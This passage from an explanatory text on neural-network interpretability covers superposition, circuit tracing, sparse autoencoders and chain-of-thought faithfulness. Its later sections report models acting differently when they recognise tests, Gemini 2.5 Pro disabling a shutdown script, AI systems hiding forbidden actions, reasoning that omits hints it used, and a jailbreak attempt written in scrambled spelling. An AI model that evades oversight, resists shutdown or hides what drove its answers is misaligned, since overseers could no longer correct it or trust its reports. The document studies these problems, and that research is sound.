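Søgaard attributes the difficulty of understanding hidden units to size, but some philosophers treat their lack of clear meaning as a separate problem. Greif reports that the philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes between not seeing how a model operates and not seeing what it represents. Boge considers the second problem characteristic of machine learning. In the standard equation for a weight bouncing on a spring, one number represents friction and another represents the spring's stiffness, so a physicist who oils the mechanism knows which number should change. A lender has no comparable way to tell what the hidden unit h1 represents.

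In a related argument, Duede says that a deep network is fully transparent mathematically, because all its weights can be inspected and a computer can work with them. But its expression is "largely semantically unintelligible", meaning that people generally can't interpret its parts in terms of what it models. In a simple regression, by contrast, each number links a result to something somebody measured. Duede therefore accepts that a very large model may still be intelligible in the philosopher John Zerilli's sense, if a person could decipher its relationships one by one.

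Whether the missing meaning matters depends on the use, and Duede thinks scientists can often do without it. Mathematicians who study knots suspected a link between a knot's geometry and a certain number from its algebra. A network trained on examples predicted the number with about 78% accuracy, against 25% for chance, which suggested the link existed. The researchers then found three geometric quantities that most affected the network's accuracy and formed a conjecture about them. The conjecture needed a separate proof, and how the network reached its predictions played no part in that. A lender who refuses a loan because of a network's output relies on that output directly, with no separate proof.

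The opposite view, presented in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, is that models usually considered more interpretable don't contain meaning either. Wentworth uses a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram seem easy to interpret, but its mathematics doesn't depend on them. The same structure could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If somebody replaces the labels with random strings, the model will calculate exactly what it did before, but a reader will find it about as informative as a neural network.

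In Wentworth's view, interpretability is the problem of connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and labeling those quantities doesn't solve it. A node called "tree" may not track trees, just as a variable called "debt" may hold monthly repayments. On this view, neural networks have the small advantage that people can easily see how little they understand.

The argument is right about labels but overstated about formalisms. In a reply to the essay, one reviewer points out that a probabilistic model may need 5 unlabelled quantities where a network needs 5,000, and that the smaller model is then easier to interpret. But if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is readable. In a small model, a reader can also often work out what the quantities mean. Somebody who found the loan program with its names scrambled could trace one value back to the income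 box on the form. Each step away from a labelled input or output makes this harder, so size matters here too.

Boge's distinction still holds to some extent, because the labels in a scientist's model often record what its parts were meant to represent. The physicist wrote that part of the equation to represent friction. In a trained network, researchers have to investigate after training whether a hidden unit represents anything in the world, and it may not.

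### More concepts than neurons

Many researchers came to fear this. They found single hidden units, or neurons, that responded to unrelated things, and called such neurons polysemantic. In a well-known image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons.

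Two neurons are enough to show how this could work for three concepts, A, B and C. Let A appear as activations of (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows spaced at equal angles. To test for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies the activations by that concept's pattern, adds the results, and replaces anything negative with zero. If only A is present, the test for A gives 1, while the tests for B and C give −0.5, which becomes zero. The two neurons can therefore represent all three concepts without confusion, as long as only one is present at a time. If A and B occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for A and B each give only about 0.5. If the two rarely occur together, this weaker signal may be worth accepting to fit in a third concept.

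Neither neuron in this example has a meaning of its own. The first is positive for A and negative for both B and C, which may have nothing else in common. If large networks work like this, labelling individual neurons won't work, and researchers must first untangle the network some other way. Most researchers in the field worked on that assumption for several years.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had helped discover polysemantic neurons, argued that the field had misread them. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the tangled neurons in the old image model to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. According to *Media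 Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have.

Cammarata also examined a language model, Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. According to Cammarata, much of what still looks like a mixture arises because a neuron's original job expands. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

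Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one treats as a single job. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported firmer measurements from another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations under study raised the model's error in predicting text by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could tell passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers still found some neurons that were truly polysemantic.

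In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model pushes it towards the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated things. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts are more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

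*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Potts's objection has less force after the November measurements. Hilton's objection is about how much of a model people understand, and it isn't resolved by showing that neurons are easier to interpret.

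*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study by a pseudonymous group, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed, for each word or piece of a word, to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The number also rose in every other family of the same basic design, though only 1.4-fold in one.

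Even with a perfect description of each of those 286,000 neurons, a reader who spent one second on each would need more than three days to work through a single word. The new findings therefore weaken the idea that a network's parts have no discoverable meaning, but they barely affect the argument from size.

### The cost of an explanation

People could hand the work of reading a network to computers, but some explanations of networks take even a computer a lot of time to find. This result comes from complexity theory, the study of how the time a computer needs grows with the size of a problem.

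Suppose a form has many yes-or-no questions, with answers coded as 1 and 0. A hidden unit that calculates max(0, b − a − c) gives 1 if the answer to b is yes and the answers to a and c are no, and 0 otherwise, so it detects one forbidden combination. Units for other combinations need only different signs and constants. If a network has one such unit for each of many forbidden combinations, and its score is 0.5 minus the sum of the units, it approves a form only if the form contains no forbidden combination.

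Determining whether this network would approve anybody means determining whether a long list of such constraints has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no method can solve every case in a time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. This difficulty arises even though the network has only one hidden layer and nothing random in it.

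Pablo Barceló and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2020 to compare networks with simpler models. One question was how few answers an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. This is easy to work out for a weighted sum by calculating how much each change would help and making the most helpful changes first. For a decision tree, a computer can go through the endpoints that give the other decision and count how many answers would have to change to reach each one. For networks, the problem is NP-complete.

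Networks did no better than the simpler models on any question the group compared, but some questions are hard to answer for the simpler models too. Finding the smallest set of answers that alone guarantees a decision is easy for weighted sums but NP-complete for decision trees. Trees do make it easy to count how many ways of filling in the remaining answers would lead to approval, which is hard for weighted sums. Whether a tree or a weighted sum is easier to explain therefore depends on the explanation someone wants.

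Federico Adolfi and colleagues later studied explanations that look inside a network. Researchers often search for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the same output without the rest. Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, and many versions of the problem remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. Less demanding searches can take little computation. If switching off every unit would change the output, one can switch units off one at a time until the output changes. The units still on just before the change form a working circuit. That circuit needs the last unit switched off, but it may contain many others it doesn't need.

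These theorems are worst-case results, showing that every efficient method fails on some networks. The network of forbidden combinations, which encodes a logic puzzle, is an example of such a network. The theorems don't show that training on loan records or scans produces such networks. Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with huge numbers of variables when they check chip designs, because those problems have structure that a program can exploit. Trained networks may have such structure too, and the evidence for clean neurons gives some reason to hope so, but only work on actual networks can settle the question.

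The theorems also concern computing time, not human understanding. If the 20 inputs of the 440-weight network were yes-or-no answers, a laptop could try all 1,048,576 possible sets of answers in moments and find, for any refused applicant, the smallest change that would lead to approval, without anyone having read the network's million formulas.

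## How much of a network's mechanism researchers can recover

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to use a trained network's weights and activations to recover the steps it carries out. For a few very small networks, they have come close to writing equivalent source code. For large language models they have recovered only fragments, and since late 2025 two of the leading teams have stopped treating a complete account as their main goal.

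### Guessing what a part does, then changing it

Researchers usually start by looking for parts of the network that might each have a recognisable function. They then connect those parts into a circuit by working out how they affect one another. Finally, they change a part while the network is running and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the circuit.

The loan network is small enough to try this by hand. The earlier guess was that h2 measures financial strain. Its circuit is simple, since h2 takes in income and debt and lowers the score. If the guess is right, switching h2 off should raise the scores of applicants whose debts are high for their income and leave the scores of comfortable applicants unchanged. For an applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 12, h1 is 5.8 and h2 is 3.8, so the score is −0.5 and the network refuses the loan. Setting h2 to zero raises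 the score to 4.06, and the network approves it. For an applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10, h2 is already zero, so switching it off changes nothing.

The experiment shows that h2 affects the decision in the way the guess implies. Observing h2 without changing it would have been weaker evidence, because a unit can rise and fall with financial strain even if nothing later in the network uses it. The experiment can't show that "financial strain" is the right name for h2, because a plainer label such as "debt is high for this income" would pass the same test.

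### A network that adds like a clock

Researchers' fullest success so far is with a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. It had learned to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. There are only 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on about 30% of them. At first it memorised those answers and failed on the rest. Much later in training it began to get the others right too, so it must have learned a general method.

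The method resembles reading a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is 270 degrees and five hours are 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, or two o'clock. The network turned each number into an angle in a similar way, and it stored the angle's cosine and sine. It could then combine two angles by multiplying and adding, using identities from school trigonometry:

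```
x = 360°·k·a / 113        y = 360°·k·b / 113
cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y
score for answer c ≈ sum over k of cos(360°·k·(a + b − c) / 113)
```

a and b are the numbers to add, and k sets how fast the clock hand turns. Every cosine in the last line equals 1 when c is the right answer, so the right answer gets the highest score.

One hand alone does not clearly separate the right answer from every wrong one. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. Adding a second hand with k = 52 lowers that wrong answer's total to about 0.03 out of 2, but an answer that is wrong by two still scores 1.87. The network in the main experiment used five hands, and few wrong answers score high on all of them.

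Nanda and colleagues found that the network's weights contained sine and cosine waves, and that most hidden units computed products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Removing the five frequencies the network used ruined its answers, while removing everything else slightly improved them.

This was possible because the network had only one layer and the researchers could run it on every possible question. They also knew the correct answers and the mathematics behind them, so they could recognise the waves they saw as trigonometry. A model that holds conversations is harder to study this way because nobody can list every conversation or give a formula for the right next word.

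### Sparse autoencoders

With language models, researchers had trouble at the very first step. Most expected superposition to make single neurons useless as candidate parts, so they trained a second network to find better ones. The usual choice was a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations at one point in the model, converts them into a much longer list of numbers called features, and tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

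```
features = max(0, E·activations + b)
rebuilt  = D·features
training minimises:  (activations − rebuilt)²  +  λ·(sum of the features)
```

E and D are tables of learned weights, and b is a list of learned constants. The first part of the training objective rewards accurate rebuilding. The second part penalises active features so that only a few are active at a time, and researchers choose λ to set the strength of that penalty. They then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature.

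In the earlier example of three concepts stored in two neurons, a sparse autoencoder could learn the three arrows (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) as its features. It would then convert the activations (−0.5, 0.87) into "B is present, A and C are absent", which can't be determined from either neuron alone. But if A and B occur together, their features each come out at only half strength, so the rebuilt activations are half the size they should be. The error, calculated as the square of the shortfall divided by the square of the original, is 25%.

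### Tracing one answer through a language model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model, but describing a circuit also requires the calculation that leads from one place to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this problem in a small 18-layer language model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company was then selling.

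In each layer of such a model, attention copies information from earlier words to later ones, and then a block of hidden units, like those in the loan network, processes it. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate these blocks. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and of every later one. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Replacing the blocks with these features gives a replacement model, whose parts people can try to label.

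The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the team had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. Because the two models can differ, researchers studying a single prompt copy the original's attention pattern into the replacement and add a correction at each layer to make its numbers match the original's exactly. These changes force the replacement to give the original's output, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

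A program draws an attribution graph from the patched version. Its points are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the likely outputs. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it leaves, multiplied by the weight connecting that feature to the next. The strengths of the arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input, just as the hidden units' contributions added up to the loan network's score. In a language model, even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The program removes the parts of the graph with little influence, which typically cuts the number of points tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph accounts for. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

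One of the traced prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that make the model more likely to output the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features for "DAG". Other features are active when the model is partway through an acronym that already has its N. The researchers tested this in the original model by reversing the features for one word at a time. Each reversal weakened the features for that word's initial. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for "DA".

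The researchers found a circuit in Haiku that is relevant to why the model invents answers. Features for familiar names suppress the model's features for being unable to answer. The team found this by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. An ordinary attribution graph would have missed it, because the graph shows only active features and the important fact here was that some features were inactive.

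### Where the tracing stops

In a companion study of Haiku, the Anthropic group reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published examples are mostly successes, so they don't represent the typical result.

Attention causes many of the failures. The researchers copy the attention pattern from the original model, so the graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. They asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). The graph traced the answer "B" back to features that were active just after the letter B in the question, but it left out the key step of how the model had picked out 1945. The team found three features by hand that seem to mark correct options, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. In July 2025 the group published a way to add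 attention to the graphs, according to the index of Anthropic's interpretability site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

The corrections leave another gap because they have arrows going out of them in the graph but none coming in, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. The team gave the model a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every point in the graph for the scrambled words was a correction, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

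Labels can mislead too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during". A feature for saying "during" should be active on all twelve, but they found none that was. They also checked features against all 10,000 possible two-digit addition problems, a kind of check that few other subjects allow, and found that they had mislabelled several features after seeing only examples of text.

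The interventions give the graphs moderate support. When the researchers switched features off in the original model, the effects on other features correlated at 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. When they made the same changes in the patched version and the original, the directions of the effects one layer later had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The disagreement then grew with every layer. For the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. A graph could pass this lenient test while being wrong in many details.

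### The error that would not go away

The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the largest for the 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%. The seriousness of these errors is hard to judge because the missing part could be noise or the step that decides the answer.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, the interpretability researcher Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much a language model worsens when its activations at a single layer pass through one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time. The model then predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The decline looks small on an ordinary scale, but the last improvements in prediction take by far the most computation to train. Nanda replied that the conversion into computation is hard to get right, which is fair, and the figure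 describes the tools of 2024. But a circuit needs features at many layers, and the errors would add up.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, ran a more practical test in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues examined whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike any in the training examples. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results, as a single hidden unit does. The team had expected a detector built from a few labelled features to be more reliable on unfamiliar prompts, because it would depend on the concept of harm and not on quirks of the examples. But the linear probes did better, and they needed little computation.

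*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a wider set of tasks. Simpler methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders at spotting poor data and misleading correlations, uses for which sparse autoencoders had at first looked promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, adds that a lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to whether a sparse autoencoder is useful. Two of the researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, belong to the DeepMind team, so their results aren't fully independent of that team's.

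These comparisons matter less than they seem to for someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer. A probe works only after a person has named the concept to look for, and it doesn't reveal how the model uses that concept. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda makes roughly this distinction between probes, which work better when researchers already know what they want to find, and sparse autoencoders, which are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Even so, if the autoencoders' features were the model's own units, we would expect a handful of them to capture a concept as simple as harmful intent at least as well as a weighted sum of raw activations, and they didn't.

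### Two teams change their aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the change of direction explicit. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely but was disappointed by the progress, including its own. It now planned to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method first, and judge its work by results on concrete tasks.

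Its main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference between the two while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this one subtraction. However, Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to be sure such an intervention removes only the awareness of being tested and has no side effects.

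In another case, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like an attempt to preserve itself. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown had confused it. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it.

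The team gave several reasons for thinking that complete reverse-engineering is still far off. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may take over its work, so an unchanged output doesn't prove the part was doing nothing. And many models now act over long sequences of steps, using tools and choosing words partly at random, so the mechanism behind one token is a small part of what people want explained. By July 2025, when the podcast host Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had already lowered the target to picking up perhaps 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, and filling the gaps with other methods.

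Anthropic's team followed a year later. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team was moving towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the need for partial answers had grown because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why.

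Lindsey still reports progress with tools that turn activations into text, so the update isn't an admission that the research failed. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Work on sparse autoencoders has also continued, and in June Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described a new variant in *Circuits Updates*. However, both teams have stopped expecting that anyone will soon be able to read a large network from end to end.

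### The case for carrying on

The best reason to keep trying is that researchers may have been dividing networks into the wrong parts. If most neurons have one main job, as Nick Cammarata argues, researchers can study the network directly, without training a second model and accounting for its reconstruction errors. Cammarata retrained the old image model with a better architecture, at sizes that differed by a factor of 300, and found it readable at every size. The smaller versions had one neuron for cars in general, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. Cammarata calls it the first non-trivial network "I feel I mostly understand".

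Earlier work provides evidence against this. When Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs from neurons, ignoring the weak activations, the neurons did clearly worse than transcoder features on the team's measures. Cammarata would blame weak tools for at least some of that gap, and it is too early to know who is right. In the pseudonymous essay *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also points out that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the neuron findings hold for those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the findings to carry over.

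Another reason for hope is that AI agents can now do a great deal of the work of reading examples, naming features and sorting them into groups, which made up much of the human labour in circuit tracing. Cammarata expects them to run experiments on neurons in large numbers. This could well produce a far more complete description of a network. It is less clear whether a person could follow it, given how many neurons a large model needs for a single word.

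Others object to the new way of choosing projects. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict the benefits of the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if every method has to beat simpler alternatives on a task, the field will keep the methods that win and drop the ones that produce understanding.

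The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should pursue basic science, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. It also replies that a task can test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who hadn't been told the goal tried to find it. This seems a good answer to the complaint about tasks in general, provided that people keep designing tasks of this kind, which a team that only wants the 8% figure has no reason to do.

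### Answers to the four questions

Researchers can now usefully describe what many neurons and features do, and for the modular addition network they can describe what nearly every part does. In a language model, these descriptions are labels, which are less precise than the code of the loan program. A label such as "Digital" gives a feature's broad subject but not exactly when the feature will be active.

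An attribution graph partly explains why the system produced a particular output for one prompt. It doesn't give the model's general rule, so the model keeps its inference-opacity. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the connections between features across all prompts, but found that many of the strongest connections have no effect because they join features that are never active together. Most connections made sense only in a narrow area such as addition. A lender that used a language model to judge applications might, with luck and expert help, learn what drove one refusal, but would have to start again for the next applicant.

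Researchers have had the most success finding what would have changed a network's output. Anyone can vary the inputs, as with the loan network's thresholds, but access to the activations allows changes that no wording of the prompt can reliably make. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, a tester can't just tell the model that it isn't in a test and expect this to work.

Even a perfect recovery of a network's mechanism adds nothing about what the network was meant to do. The people who trained the modular addition network wanted correct remainders, but nobody had decided that it should use cosines or five speeds to get them. Nanda and colleagues could confirm that the recovered method was correct by checking it against the rules of arithmetic. A network that grades borrowers has no such rule to check against, so even if researchers fully recovered its method, the lender would still have to decide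 whether refusing people on that basis is acceptable.

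## Asking a model to explain itself

The loan network can't answer questions, so anyone who wants its reasons has to work them out from its weights or behaviour. A language model asked why it did something will usually answer, often in clear and sensible prose. The model generates this answer, called a self-report, one token at a time, as it does any other text.

### Justification, prediction and report

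Suppose the lender replaces the loan network with a language model, which approves the applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 12. Asked why, the model might answer that 40 is a comfortable income for someone with debts of 12. This is a plausible justification, and a loan officer could accept it whatever the model had computed. The model might also answer that it would have refused the loan if the debts had been 17. This is a prediction of its own behaviour, and the lender can check it by resubmitting the application with only that figure changed. Or it might answer that it compared the ratio of debt to income with a limit. This is a report of the process, and it is faithful only if the model computed that ratio and used it in the decision.

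An answer can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another. It may give a sound justification for a loan decision even if the applicant's postcode determined that decision. It may also predict every decision correctly but get the steps wrong. The rule "approve if income exceeds about twice the debt plus 6.4" predicts every decision of the old loan network, but it leaves out the two hidden units that produced those decisions.

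### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers found a clear mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku did a sum and how it said it did it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) retells the case for general readers. Asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. The researchers traced two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, with features for a final 6 and a final 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5.

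When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This explanation is wrong only about what the network did. It correctly justifies the answer, because carrying the 1 does give 95, and it would predict the model's answers to other sums quite well, since the network's actual method gives the same totals when both methods work.

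Training on human text makes this answer likely, because each correction to the weights serves only to improve the prediction of the next token. Training therefore favours any internal method that gets a sum right, including one that no person would use. But where a page explains a sum, training favours the words a person would write, and people write about carrying the 1. No correction compares the explanation with the method, and a faithful account of the two parallel paths would have counted as an error, because the person who wrote the page had described something else. MYCIN avoided this problem because it took its answers to WHY from the rules it was applying.

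A model's written working can also be faithful. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, they found features for taking the square root of 64, an intermediate step stated in its working. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, its working described a calculation, but they found no trace of it. If they also suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to produce steps that led to that answer. Their tools capture only a fraction of the network's computation, so failing to find the cosine calculation is weaker evidence than finding the square-root features.

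### Hints that models use and don't mention

Tracing takes hours of human effort even for a short prompt, so most tests of faithfulness avoid it. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers give such a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

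Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025. When the models had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

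This doesn't show that models became more likely to acknowledge hints in a year. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the second test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and the service that hosted the model may have updated it. The results also depend heavily on the grading method. A second method, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

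Differences within the test are easier to trust. Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same option before. Model size made little difference, and two models of the same size, 32 billion weights, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The results are worse for people who see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, against 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement in their final answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, which leaves little reason to discuss hints.

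A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the hint had no effect. In about 3,100 of the 29,880 runs with a written hint, the model followed the hint without acknowledging it. Even if the reasoning never mentioned the hint in the runs where the hint didn't change the answer, the hint would still have changed the answer in roughly 14% of the runs that didn't mention it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for the hint's words can mislead because a model may repeat a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider option B, which it then chooses for the reasons it writes down. Those reasons may have played a real part, but someone who asks why the answer changed from A to B still needs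 to know about the hint.

Acknowledging a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning faithful either. In a 2023 experiment that Young also describes, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the written steps much more in some tasks than in others.

### Concepts planted in the activations

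*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025, tested whether a model can report something present only in its activations, unlike a hint in the prompt, which anyone can read.

Lindsey first computed a pattern of activations for each of 50 words. For "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it processed this prompt. To pass, the model had to report an injection and name the right concept. It also had to report the injection before using the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

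Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting the patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was no did not make it say yes more often, so the patterns were not simply biasing it toward yes. In one failed trial, where the injected word was "ocean", the model denied detecting any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

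In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the bread pattern into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its own output depended partly on its earlier activations, which the conversation's text doesn't show. So a language model can have some access to its earlier internal states, even though Haiku did not use such access in its account of its sum.

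The 20% figure is for the layer and injection strength that worked best of the many Lindsey tried. When Lindsey asked more vaguely whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 trials suggested that it was aware of the injection. Opus 4.1 also called one injected concept "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that the model may invent such details. People don't normally add patterns to a model's activations, so the result may not apply to ordinary use.

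In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that the prompt strongly affects whether a model detects injected concepts. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights detected them only 0.3% of the time, but 39.9% of the time when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%. Signs of detection were already present inside the model but weakened in its last layers, so a model's denial may reflect how it learned to respond more than a lack of information. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the ability mainly to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Like Lindsey's earlier work, it found no false alarms, but Lindsey was also on this team, so the result is not independent confirmation.

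In these tests, researchers ask a model what is in its activations. A lender who asks why the model refused a loan also needs to know which of those contents affected the decision and how.

### Models trained to read activations

Researchers can also train a second model to answer questions about the first one's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) adapted a copy of the first model. They added the recorded activations at placeholder positions in the copy's prompt, followed by a question in English. They trained the copy on about a million examples with known answers, such as which instructions the first model had received, whether a film review was positive, or which words came just before or after the text that produced the activations.

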